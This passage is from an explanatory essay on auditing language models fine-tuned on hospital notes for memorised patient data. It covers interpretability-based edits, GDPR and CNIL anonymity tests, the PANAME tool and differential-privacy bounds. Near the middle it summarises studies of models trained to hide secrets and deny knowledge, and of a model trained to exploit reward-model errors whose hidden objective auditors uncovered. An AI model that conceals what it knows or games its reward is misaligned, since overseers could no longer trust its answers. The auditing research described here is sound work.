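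W and V are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training makes â as close to a as possible. If k is 2 and five features come out as 0.1, 3.0, 0.4, 2.2 and 0.3, only the 3.0 and the 2.2 survive. If the feature with the value 3.0 is active mainly on email addresses, an engineer can set it to zero and pass the rebuilt activation on to the next layer. (Sparse autoencoders trained twice on the same model can find different features.)

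Frikha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the Enron emails, ran 1,538 emails containing addresses through it, and picked the features, out of 65,536, that were most active from the address onwards. They then asked for people's email addresses with prompts such as "The email address of Karen Arnold is". The unedited model gave the right address for 5.15% of prompts. With 2,000 features switched off, it gave the right address for 0.01%, and its average accuracy on three sets of quiz questions fell from 58.5% to 58.1%. A variant that pushes the features away from the direction associated with addresses reduced leakage to 0.0%, with accuracy of 58.2%. On Llama2-7b, switching off 2,000 features also reduced leakage to 0.0%, with accuracy of 64.6%.

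The researchers also switched off 2,000 of the model's 2,304 original activation values at each position, without the autoencoder. Leakage again fell to 0.01%, and accuracy fell about three points, to 55.4%. They take this as evidence that features are the better target, but the comparison is between deleting 3% of the features and deleting 87% of the values. Such a small loss of accuracy after deleting 87% of the values suggests that the quizzes are not a sensitive test of damage.

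None of the quizzes requires an email address either. The chosen features respond to addresses in general, so the edit may work by making the model bad at writing any address, including the appointment desk's. A hospital might accept that, but the method would have suppressed a type of text without finding anyone's details. The hospital could check by putting an address in the prompt and asking the model to copy it.

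Mashnoor, Akyash and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to trade secrets in *CircuitGuard*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 2,000 hardware designs, 300 of which they marked as proprietary, although all came from open sources. They weakened 275 features that responded differently to the marked designs and to designs the model had not seen. The similarity of generated designs to the marked ones fell by up to 80%. The share of generated designs that worked fell from 42% to 36%, compared with 24% before any fine-tuning. The marked designs included cryptographic cores, so some features may respond to a design's subject rather than to whether the model has memorised it.

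### Cutting the connections that carry names

PATCH targets the connections between a model's components. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned six small models, with 117 million to 1.7 billion weights, on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. For each type of personal data, they took 1,000 passages and replaced the detail with another of the same type, such as "New York" with "Berlin". They scored every connection by its effect on the model's prediction, using a form of attribution patching, and kept the top 5% or 1%. They then disabled the connections that ranked high for names, locations and race alike.

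To measure leakage, they drew 10,000 samples from each model without a prompt and ignored any details the model had already produced before fine-tuning. Recall is the share of personal details in the training data that appeared in the samples. For GPT2-Medium, recall fell from 8.5% to 1.2%, while perplexity rose from about 9 to 10. For GPT2-Large, recall fell from about 11% to 1.8%, and perplexity stayed within one point of the original.

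Combining PATCH with differentially private training at an epsilon of 8 reduced recall to below 1% in every model. On GPT2-Small, perplexity was 19.5 with both defences, 18.3 with private training alone and 10.3 with neither. On GPT2-Large, recall dropped to about 1%, but precision, the share of details in the output that were real, reached about 80%. For example, a model's samples might contain 2,000 names before a defence, of which 800 are real, and 100 names after it, of which 80 are real. Far fewer people are exposed, but each name an attacker sees is twice as likely to be real. A review that reports only the number of leaks would miss this increase in precision.

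Sampling without a prompt also doesn't cover the attacker Mrs Aldous has most reason to fear, someone who knows her name and asks about her. PATCH may well work against that attacker too, but we can't tell from this test.

Hughes and colleagues report that what they call leakage circuits persist in models with other defences, and conclude that those defences leave the mechanism in place. But the circuits could persist even in a model that had memorised no one's details. Swapping one city for another reveals the connections a model uses to predict cities, and a model needs those connections whether or not it has memorised where a particular applicant was arrested.

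### Are the data gone after an edit?

If switching off 200 neurons stops the model from giving Mrs Aldous's number, and switching off 200 random neurons doesn't, that is good evidence that the model needed some of those neurons to answer that prompt. It is weak evidence that the number is gone, because a different prompt may produce it through other neurons. The edit may also have only moved the number from the model's most likely answer to its third most likely, in which case an attacker who samples repeatedly will still find it.

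The proper comparison is with a model that was never trained on the data. Wu and colleagues made this comparison in their work on the seesaw effect, using GPT-2 with the Enron telephone numbers and with medical reports from the MIMIC collection. The reports came with names, ages and sexes blanked out, so the researchers filled in invented ones. They scored leakage of these details by reciprocal rank, which gives a token 100 if it is the model's first choice, 50 if second, and so on. The table also includes their improved edit, which shifts the privacy neurons' activations by an amount calculated from pairs of texts with and without the private details.

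| GPT-2 model | Exposure of telephone numbers | Reciprocal rank, medical reports | Perplexity (telephone test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 16.13 | 82.77 | 8.83 |
| Privacy neurons set to zero | 11.85 | 75.92 | 9.87 |
| Privacy neurons shifted | 9.23 | 64.39 | 8.92 |
| Differentially private training | 10.45 | 68.15 | 11.36 |
| Retrained without the private data | 3.44 | 51.68 | 9.03 |

The retrained model scores above zero because some details, such as a common first name, are easy to guess. The better edit removed 54% of the exposure above the retrained model's level for telephone numbers and 59% for medical reports. That is a useful reduction, since the edit took about 40 minutes of computing for the telephone numbers and three hours for the medical reports, compared with 68 hours for retraining. But a hospital would be wrong to tell patients that such an edit had deleted their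 data.

An edit can also lower exposure too far. When Wu and colleagues shifted more than 3,500 neurons, average exposure fell to 1.39, below the retrained model's 3.44. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TRAP* that a protected model may rank details from its training data below details outside it. An attacker can then reverse the membership test and pick out the details that rank unusually low.

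Altered prompts have undone several repairs of this kind. Huang and colleagues found this with edited language models, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found it with pruned image generators. Further training could also bring suppressed text back, and Merullo and colleagues expect this for their curvature edit. The hospital could test for this by briefly fine-tuning the edited model on other patients' notes and asking for Mrs Aldous's number again. It should run the same test on a model that has never seen her notes. If only the edited model produces the number, the edit hid the number without removing it.

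PrivacyScalpel and CircuitGuard change a model's activations while it runs but leave its weights unchanged. A hospital that runs the model on its own servers can keep the protection switched on, but if it gives the weights to another hospital, anyone there can run the model without that protection.

### Preventing memorisation during training

TRAP, a method from Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, acts earlier and doesn't need to find anything inside the model. The developer splits the training records at random into two halves and trains a reference model on one half. While the real model trains on the other half, the method compares the two models' probabilities for each token:

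advantage = log(probability under the model) − log(probability under the reference).

Both models can learn that pneumonia patients often receive antibiotics, so neither has much of an advantage in predicting that. Only the real model is trained on Mrs Aldous's number. If it gives the next digits a probability of 0.6 and the reference gives them 0.2, its advantage is log 3, or about 1.1. A penalty applies to every token whose advantage exceeds a threshold, so nobody has to mark which tokens are private. At a weight of 1, the penalty exactly cancels the ordinary pressure to learn that token. If the advantage on each of the ten tokens in a number is at most 0.1, the model can make the whole number at most e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as the reference does.

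The team tested TRAP on student essays, invented job applications, and published clinical cases with invented patient identifiers attached. On the clinical cases, a model counted as leaking if it could give the diagnosis from the identifier alone. In models with 70 million to 8 billion weights, TRAP brought the strongest of four membership scores close to that of a model with no fine-tuning, with little loss of accuracy. Differentially private training reached that level only by losing most of the improvement from fine-tuning.

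In an experiment directly relevant to the hospital's rare patients, the researchers hid 20 records, each containing an unguessable four-digit number, among 2,000 job applications. They stopped training when loss on new records was lowest, the usual precaution against overfitting. The model still memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly, because loss on the common records had kept improving for several passes, and each pass showed the model the rare records again. TRAP removed most of this memorisation too, though 20 numbers are too few for exact comparisons.

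TRAP requires the developer to train a second model, and the released model learns from only half the records. The method also has no mathematical guarantee, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues did not test it against attackers who adapt by training their own comparison models.

### Secrets that a model doesn't state

In all of these studies, the researchers knew which details to look for. An auditor would also like to find information that a model uses but does not disclose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is possible by training models to keep secrets. One model gave hints about a secret word but would not say it. Another followed instructions written in code but would not reveal them. A third answered health and lifestyle questions as if the user were a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denied knowing the user's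 sex.

A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. In some trials it received evidence from inside the audited model, including the most distinctive features from a sparse autoencoder and the output of the "logit lens", which converts the activations at a middle layer directly into words. When the third model refused to state the user's sex, these methods sometimes produced words such as "female". In most settings the auditor guessed better with internal evidence than from the replies alone. For the secret word and the user's sex, the same kind of evidence did not help when it was taken from the original model, before training on the secret.

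Prompting still did better. The researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let it continue, or had it write the user's next message. The auditor then succeeded more than 90% of the time with the coded instructions and the user's sex. Nearly every method failed on direct questions about the secret word, though prompting improved when the researchers asked for the word in another language. Direct questions were particularly hard for internal methods because a model can refuse to answer without using the secret, so its activations may contain no trace of it.

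How the researchers planted the secret also affects the result. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models without mixing in unrelated conversations. This skewed the activations towards the secret and made the internal methods look unrealistically good on the secret word. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, studied the problem with 61 small models trained in seven ways to have one of three harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched models with the same habit for how often the habit appeared. One internal method, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the habit 41% of the time on average. It succeeded only 16% of the time in models that had picked up the habit by training on another model's answers. Adding unrelated training data had no consistent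 effect.

These habits are much broader than one patient's telephone number, so the percentages don't apply to a privacy review. The comparison between methods is more useful. The best results generally came from subtracting the original model's activations from those of the trained one, but many auditors don't have the original model. The hospital does, because it fine-tuned a model that someone else had built. Its reviewer should keep a copy of that model, and should try the prompts, which take less work, before looking at any activations.

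## How is a privacy review carried out, and where do interpretability methods enter?

If the hospital's model still holds data about Mrs Aldous, the hospital has legal duties towards her whenever it uses the model or passes it on. In the European Union, these duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies to information about identifiable people but not to anonymous information. A privacy review in the EU therefore has to determine whether the trained model is anonymous.

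### The legal test

The main guidance is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection authorities. The Irish authority had asked whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The board answered that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that somebody will extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The board describes the permitted likelihood as "insignificant" but gives no number.

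The test applies to every person, so a good average isn't enough. If 49,990 patients are safe and ten are not, nearly any average will look excellent, but the model will still fail. The EDPB counts membership inference among the risks, along with the inference of personal data from the model, even when that data is inaccurate. Authorities have to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", which depend on cost, time, available technology and what else the attacker knows. They must consider direct access to the model as well as queries, and must take into account people who were never supposed to have access. They may accept less testing for a model that only a few employees can use than for one that anybody can download.

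In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR that could have affected this, as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Jones Day's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that information would count as personal data only for a holder who could reasonably identify the person. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition. That definition still applied in late October, because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its position and final negotiations can't start until it does.

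The hospital has the original notes and can match almost any leaked detail to a patient, so it would have gained little from the Commission's version. A partner hospital without those notes might have gained more. If the model revealed a rare diagnosis but no name, the partner could perhaps have argued that it held no personal data.

The EDPB has moved somewhat in that direction. Under its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people (Chatzitheodorou, 2026, *It's all 'relative'*). The board took comments until 30 October 2026. The final text will matter for models because, under the 2024 opinion, authorities should apply the most recent guidance on anonymisation.

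*Explaining de-identification* (Rijo, 2026) describes de-identification as altering a dataset so that nobody can tie its records to the people in them. Under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, a hospital can de-identify records either by removing 18 listed kinds of identifier or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Neither route prescribes a test of a model trained on the records, so a hospital could satisfy the rule before training starts. The EU approach also covers the trained model, which matters for patients with rare profiles, because a model can memorise those profiles even without names.

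### The French procedure

*Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), a guidance sheet from the CNIL, the French data protection authority, gives the most detailed instructions for applying the EU test. It starts with indicators that a model may contain personal data. If we suppose the hospital's model has a billion weights and its 50,000 notes average 400 tokens each, the model has nearly all of these indicators.

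| Indicator | The hospital's model |
|---|---|
| Identifying details in the training data | Names and telephone numbers |
| Rare or unusual people | The patient with the metabolic disorder |
| Duplicated records | Histories pasted from note to note |
| Many weights for the amount of data | 50 weights for every token of the notes |
| Overfitting | 98% of codes right on training notes, 80% on new ones |
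| No differential privacy | None used |
| Personal data in fine-tuning | All 50,000 notes |
| Output that resembles the training data | Drafts of discharge summaries |
| Successful attacks on similar models | Several published ones |

One indicator can be enough to require attack tests, and a model that shows none may still have memorised some data. The CNIL expects most models trained on personal data to need testing.

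Its list of tests includes regurgitation (the model repeats training data), membership inference, exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction. Model inversion infers features of the training data from the model, and reconstruction tries to rebuild the records themselves. The last item on the list, the only one that isn't an attack, measures how much the model's architecture can memorise. It is of limited use to the hospital. Suppose experiments show that the architecture can store two bits per weight. A billion weights can then hold 250 megabytes, and 50,000 notes of two kilobytes each take up 100 megabytes. The model has room for every note, but the hospital can't tell from this measure which notes, if any, the model stored.

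The CNIL recommends starting with the easiest attacks. In its example, which is close to ours, a hospital trains a language model on public text and then fine-tunes it on medical reports, after replacing the patients' identifying details with pseudonyms. Simple queries extract personal data from the public text, but nothing from the reports. The hospital may stop there, which takes less work, but it must then assume that the reports are just as easy to extract and protect everything as if it had already leaked. Or it may go on to harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are.

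A provider can also put a model that isn't anonymous inside a system that filters its outputs and blocks access to its weights. Using that system may fall outside the GDPR if the protections are strong enough, but the CNIL always requires attack tests for such systems. The hospital could use this option for its own doctors, but it would not help if the hospital gave the weights to someone else.

The documentation has to cover the measures the provider took, the test results and the attackers it considered, from the weakest to the strongest. The EDPB also wants to know who tested the model, when, how and to what extent. If an authority can't confirm from the documentation that the measures were effective, it may find the provider in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if no one has extracted data from the model.

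Providers should repeat the analysis regularly, because attacks improve. If someone extracts patient data, the hospital may have to notify the CNIL within 72 hours and inform the patients if the risk to them is high. The CNIL can also require that the model be retrained or withdrawn. A provider that had tested properly and reacted correctly may escape liability if the attack was unforeseeable, which is a practical reason to keep the records.

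### Where interpretability evidence fits

The French procedure does not require auditors to examine features, circuits or heatmaps. They could still submit interpretability findings, because the EDPB calls its list of evidence non-exhaustive and both authorities accept theoretical analysis alongside attack results. I expect these findings to be most useful in three places.

Interpretability methods can first help the reviewer choose which records to attack. A hospital can't run thousands of prompts against each of 50,000 notes, so it has to pick the ones most likely to leak. Vanier and Dentan (2025) propose doing this while the model is still in training, and self-influence or gradient uniqueness could serve the same purpose. A poor ranking only wastes effort, as long as the reviewer also tests a random sample and never treats a low score as proof of safety.

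Internal methods could also help explain a leak. Once an extraction test has made the model name Mrs Aldous's drug, training-data attribution can suggest which notes the name came from, and activation patching can show which of the model's components helped produce it. The hospital may then find that the source was a referral letter it had forgotten was in the training set.

Interpretability methods could also help check a repair. An output filter can hide a telephone number that is still in the weights, but the legal test covers people with direct access to the weights. A reviewer with that access can remove the filter and test the model like an edited one, with varied prompts and brief further training.

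### PANAME

Until recently, a hospital that wanted to run the listed attacks had to assemble them from research code. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) explains that a shared software library is needed because the literature is scattered, its code often needs a lot of work before a company can use it, and there is no standard way to write the tests. The CNIL steers the PANAME (Privacy Auditing of AI Models) project and supplies the legal framework. PEReN, the French government's centre of expertise on digital platforms, leads the development. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, contributes knowledge of attacks, and the research project IPoP provides the scientific leadership.

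The partners began in June 2025 and gave themselves 18 months. In early 2026 they recruited testers through the CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call open to public and private organisations in the EU. Applicants state on the form what access they could give the library, such as the model's outputs, its raw scores for each answer (logits), its loss or the gradients of its last layer. They also state whether they could supply shadow models, which some attacks need for comparison. An explanatory annex mentions activations as another possible source of information. The official tool therefore allows for internal signals as inputs to attacks.

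Lausson's *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA* (2026) reports that the first version of PANAME came out on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *CNIL, Inria, PEReN and ANSSI release PANAME*, the tool runs membership inference, data reconstruction and attribute inference, which means guessing a missing detail about a person. It works with or without access to a model's internals and covers the whole audit, from connecting to the model to writing the report. About thirty companies tried it before release. The partners warn that a negative result can't rule out a leak.

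PANAME should make audits cheaper and easier to compare. It is too new for anyone to know how well its attacks work relative to the best published ones.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose the hospital wants to let its own doctors use the model and to give the weights to a partner hospital. It planned the review before fine-tuning, because it can't add canaries afterwards. All the results below are invented.

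| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| Arrange access and describe the attackers | Established, and part of the regulators' guidance |
| Plant canaries | Established in research, but not on the CNIL's list |
| Rank real notes by internal signals | Proposal |
| Confirm by extraction | Established, and on the CNIL's list |
| Repair by cleaning the data and retraining | Established |
| Repair by editing the model | Proposal |
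| Retest and report | Established, and part of the regulators' guidance |

The reviewer gets the weights, the training notes, the code, the saved checkpoints and the original model from before fine-tuning. The hospital set aside 5,000 random notes from the same wards and months as the training notes, and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on other notes from those wards. The reviewer describes three attackers: a curious doctor who can only type prompts, an engineer at the partner hospital who has the weights, and a former employee who has obtained the weights and remembers who attended the HIV clinic. Because the weights will leave the hospital, the reviewer has to assume in the tests that attackers have full access to the model.

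Before training, the team wrote 1,000 invented notes, called canaries, and added a random 500 to the training data. The reviewer sets the threshold of a membership test so that it flags five of the 500 canaries left out (1%), and finds that it flags 140 of the 500 included (28%). The model therefore retains traces of individual notes, so the reviewer moves on to the real notes.

**Internal screening.** The reviewer computes self-influence for all 50,000 notes and selects the 500 with the highest scores. To test whether self-influence is worth computing, the reviewer also selects the 500 notes whose loss fell most between the original model and the fine-tuned one, a comparison that requires only model outputs, and another 500 notes at random.

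To test for extraction, reviewers prompt the model with five versions of each note's opening and sample 20 completions per version, for 150,000 completions in all. They count a detail as leaked only if the second copy of the model, which was not trained on the note, does not produce it.

| Group of 500 notes | Notes that leaked a personal detail |
|---|---|
| Highest self-influence | 40 |
| Largest fall in loss | 36 |
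| Random | 5 |

Both rankings do much better than chance. They have 30 leaking notes in common, and self-influence found ten more that the simpler ranking missed. If neither ranking found any of the five leaking notes that were selected at random, the reviewer has found 51 in total.

The random group is the most informative about the model as a whole. Five of its 500 notes leaked, or 1%, which suggests about 500 leaking notes among the 50,000, with a 95% interval from roughly 160 to 1,160. Even at the low end, the reviewer has found fewer than a third of the leaking notes, so a hospital that deleted only the 51 known ones would leave most of them in place.

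**Repair.** A text search shows that 31 of the 51 notes contain histories that doctors pasted from one note to another. Most of the rest describe rare conditions. A few leaks don't match the wording of any single note, so the reviewer uses influence functions to find their likely sources. An output filter would protect patients only from the curious doctor, and the engineer might still be able to recover the data after an edit to the model. The hospital therefore removes the duplicates, replaces names and numbers throughout the 50,000 notes, treats the canaries the same way, and fine-tunes the original model again.

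In the retest, the 51 notes no longer leak, and neither does any note in a new random sample of 1,000. The leak rate for this attack is therefore below about 0.3%, or 150 notes, with 95% confidence. The membership test still flags 45 of the 500 canaries, or 9%, at a threshold that flags 1% of the canaries left out of training. So the former employee could still sometimes confirm that a patient's note was in the training set.

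Given these results, the hospital can't call the model anonymous. The report records the attackers, the tests, their settings and all the counts, including those from before the repair. It keeps the attack results separate from the internal rankings, which helped choose the notes but don't support any conclusion about safety. It also sets a date for the next review and requires an earlier one if the hospital retrains the model or someone publishes a stronger attack.

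The hospital may still be able to use and share the model, but the GDPR requires it to have a legal basis, inform patients and provide adequate security. The CNIL (2025) promised guidance on what the GDPR requires for models that aren't anonymous, and in its January 2026 sheet it still described that guidance as forthcoming.

### Does internal access help auditors?

The figure of ten extra notes is invented, and nobody has measured the real number well. The nearest controlled evidence comes from an "auditing game", in which one group plants a fault in a model and others try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three teams that had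 the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

This result supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary prompting. With only four teams, differences in skill could also have affected the outcome.

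The game also did not test privacy. A hidden objective affects many of a model's answers, so auditors have many chances to notice it, while a memorised telephone number may appear after only one kind of prompt. The later tests used planted secrets and habits instead of memorised records, and internal methods had mixed results. A simple privacy version would have two groups of auditors search the same model for canaries for the same number of hours. Both groups would have the training data, but only one would have access to the activations.

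### When the review itself leaks

A review can expose the patients it is meant to protect, including through model explanations. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021) showed in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* that explanations computed from gradients can reveal whether a record was in the training data.

In a simple classifier that turns a score into a probability p, the gradient of p with respect to each input is proportional to p(1 − p). If the model is 99% sure of a note it trained on, that factor is 0.0099. If it is 70% sure of a similar new note, the factor is 0.21, about 21 times as large. Somebody who sees an unscaled heatmap of these gradients can therefore estimate the model's confidence, and from that how likely the note is to have been in the training data, even if the hospital hides the probabilities.

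Explanations that display training examples can expose private data directly. If the hospital's software explains a diagnosis code by showing the three most influential training notes, the user sees three patients' notes. If the user submits a note from the training set, that note may well come first in the list, which confirms that it was used in training. Displays of sparse autoencoder features have the same problem, because researchers usually work out what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most. For a rare disease, those passages may all come from one patient. The reviewer can reduce this risk by choosing the passages from public or invented text, though some features may then have no good examples.

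The review's working files are also sensitive. A list of the 500 notes with the highest self-influence probably singles out the patients who are easiest to recognise. Extraction logs contain the leaked details in plain text, and anyone who trains a probe on the saved activations can learn what was in a note. The second copy of the model may also have memorised the other patients' notes it was trained on.

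The CNIL warns PANAME's testers that the tests may themselves count as processing personal data. It tells them to work in a secure environment, restrict access to authorised people, keep a record of what they do, and not use the results to make decisions about any individual. The hospital should do the same, and should delete the extracted text once it has confirmed the repair. Its report can state how many notes leaked without quoting from them.

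## What can an interpretability-based review certify, and what can it not?

A reviewer could conclude that the hospital's model leaks Mrs Aldous's telephone number, that it leaks little under the tests in the report, or that it cannot leak. One good example proves that her number leaks. Showing that the model leaks little requires a large sample of clean tests. Showing that it cannot leak requires ruling out leaks from every prompt and attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. The European standard for an anonymous model is nearly as strict, because extraction has to be very unlikely for every person in the training data.

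### One confirmed extraction

If a model fine-tuned on patient notes completes "Mrs Aldous can be reached on" with her real phone number, and a copy fine-tuned without her notes does not, then the model leaks her number. The reviewer can establish this without knowing which weights store the number, and the finding stands even if a thousand prompts about other patients reveal nothing private.

The detail has to be hard to guess. A random nine-digit number will almost never come up by luck, but if 40% of the patients on a ward take warfarin, a model that names warfarin gives little evidence of having memorised a patient's record. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) planted canaries in the data for a small language model, then tried to reproduce them from their openings by guesswork alone. Guessing reproduced 32.1% of the easier canaries and none of the 39 harder ones.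 An auditor who extracted one of the easier canaries could not tell from that alone whether the model had memorised it. A membership test had an AUC close to 1 for both easy and hard canaries, so it is the better test for guessable details such as a common drug.

A deployed chatbot can also repeat text it has just looked up. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release, describes how Google's Gemini collects web pages in real time to answer questions about current events. If the hospital's system can search patient records, the reviewer has to turn off search before attributing a leak to the weights.

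### What a clean test shows

Suppose the reviewer sends 10,000 independent prompts, drawn at random from the kind that doctors write, and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)^10,000.

That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit. The limit is weak when there are few tests. For the 39 canaries that guessing never reproduced, the true success rate could still be as high as 7.4%.

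A rate of 0.03% may be too high anyway. If the hospital's doctors send 20,000 prompts a day, it allows six leaks a day.

The limit applies only to prompts like those in the sample. Suppose a phrase that occurs in one in a million doctors' prompts makes the model output a patient's note. The 10,000 prompts will miss the phrase 99% of the time, but an attacker who knows it can get the note on every attempt. The prompts also have to be independent. If the reviewer sent 200 prompts about each of 50 patients, the sample size is 50 patients, and up to 5.8% of all patients could still be at risk.

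Sampling is a poor fit for a legal test that protects every person. If the reviewer tests 10,000 of the 50,000 notes, chosen at random, and none leaks, as many as 13 of the others could still leak at the same confidence level. Testing all 50,000 would remove this uncertainty, but notes could still leak under prompts the hospital hasn't tried. The formula doesn't apply to notes picked for their high self-influence, because they aren't a random sample. A clean result on those notes is reassuring only to the extent that ranking by self-influence is known to find leaks.

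The choice of test matters as much as the number of prompts. Che and colleagues prove that loss-based memorisation scores and extractability do not bound each other, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the other.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Testing can show that a model leaks little, but no amount of testing can show that it cannot leak. Leaving a patient's notes out of training comes closest to ruling out leaks, since a model can't memorise notes it wasn't trained on, though it may still learn about her from a relative's notes. For patients whose notes the hospital does use, it needs a proof, and differential privacy provides one about the training procedure.

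Che and colleagues work out what the guarantee implies for counterfactual memorisation. Call a note's average score p with the note in training and q without it, and suppose the score runs from 0 to 1. Under pure differential privacy, p can be at most e^ε times q, and 1 − q can be at most e^ε times 1 − p. The largest difference that satisfies both conditions is

(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2).

At an epsilon of 1, p can be 73% when q is 27%, so the limit on their difference is 0.46. The note on the metabolic disorder, which scored 0.45 in the earlier example, falls just under this limit. The limit is 0.05 at an epsilon of 0.1, 0.96 at an epsilon of 4, and 0.9993 at an epsilon of 8, which rules out almost nothing.

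The guarantee also covers only one record. If the training data contain an even number k of copies of a note, the limit rises to 1 − e^(−kε/2). A history that a doctor pasted into ten notes has a limit of 0.993 even at ε = 1. The hospital should apply the guarantee to all of a patient's notes together, which usually requires adding more noise.

The bound on extraction is more useful. An attacker's chance of obtaining a secret from the model is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without the model, plus δ. The table gives the limits for one guess at a secret whose possible values are equally likely.

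| Secret | Entropy | Limit at epsilon 1 | Limit at epsilon 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 200 diagnosis codes | 7.6 bits | 1.4% | 99.97% |
| Four-digit PIN | 13.3 bits | 0.03% | 30% |
| Six-digit number | 19.9 bits | 0.0003% | 0.3% |
| Nine-digit number | 29.9 bits | Under 0.0001% | 0.0003% |

Entropy here means min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the chance that the attacker's best guess is right. To keep the risk of extraction below τ when the attacker has m guesses, a secret needs at least

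ε · log₂e + log₂(m/τ) bits,

for any τ up to one half. With an epsilon of 8, one guess and a risk limit of 1%, that is 11.5 + 6.6, or about 18 bits. A random nine-digit number has enough and a four-digit PIN doesn't. To protect the PIN to the same standard, the hospital would need an epsilon of about 4.6 or less.

Many of the facts patients most want to keep private have very little entropy. Whether somebody has HIV, for example, is a yes-or-no fact, and a colleague may already have a good idea which it is. The calculation also has to assume the attacker knows everything else in the training data. A guarantee that covers only Mrs Aldous's notes doesn't protect her telephone number if it is also in her husband's notes.

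These figures are worst cases, and trained models can leak far less. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million weights, in 28 settings with epsilons from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each canary. Measured memorisation never exceeded 0.006, and they extracted nothing. Without the privacy noise, memorisation reached 0.55 for canaries with eight copies. A hospital that trains at an epsilon of 8 can therefore report a low measured leak rate along with its guarantee. It should report the two separately, because only the guarantee applies to attacks nobody has tried.

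The guarantee also has to be in place from the start, so a reviewer who receives a finished model can't add it. It covers the fine-tuning notes but not the public text that the original model learned from, and it depends on the code being correct.

### Why internal evidence is hard to turn into a guarantee

A reviewer who didn't control a model's training faces obstacles in proving that the finished model holds no patient's data, even with access to every weight. One is that the methods for reading activations don't give a unique answer. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data, changing only the random numbers they started from. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest counterpart in the other and counted the two as shared if they pointed in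 nearly the same direction. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features in each autoencoder, only 30% of the features were shared.

Some of the features without a counterpart were meaningful. In a smaller model, for example, one autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other autoencoder responded to single characters and fragments inside longer words. Training more autoencoders reduced the share of features without a counterpart only slowly. With nine, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

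For the hospital, this means that finding no feature for HIV-clinic patients in one autoencoder is poor evidence that the model doesn't represent them, because another autoencoder might have one.

Similarly, a circuit that accounts for a behaviour isn't necessarily the only one that does. When either of two attention heads is enough to produce a detail, two auditors can report different circuits that both pass the usual test. For example, Lasy and colleagues found a larger and a smaller circuit that both worked on their test of how a recitation continues.

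A search also covers only what the auditor decided to look for. A probe for telephone numbers won't detect a rare diagnosis, and even a perfect list of features wouldn't show which combinations of them identify a person. A village, an occupation and a year of birth are each ordinary features, but together they may be enough to identify someone.

Some of this instability comes from how people build autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an older design that penalises the total activity of the features. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) derive conditions under which two training runs must give nearly the same result. They let features take negative values, penalised features that overlap when they are active together, and computed the features in several steps instead of one. They measured stability as the share of features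 activated by either of two runs on an input that both runs activated. On artificial data with a known list of features, the three changes together raised this share from 11% to 99.7%.

The changes worked less well on real models. On Pythia-160M, the share rose from 40% to 63% with negative values alone, but was only 38% with all three changes. On DINOv2, an image model, the best version raised it from 52% to 59%. Nelson and colleagues call stability a "bare minimum" requirement for some uses. An audit is surely one of them, though two runs that agree could still both miss the same patient.

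If switching off a feature stops a leak and switching off random features doesn't, that finding holds even though another autoencoder would divide the activations differently. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model has no leak.

### Proofs built on interpretability

Auditors can best answer these doubts by using interpretability findings to prove properties of the model. This already works for simple models. In the hospital's additive model, the curves show the auditor exactly how far any one input can move a prediction. That result holds for every possible patient, including those nobody tested.

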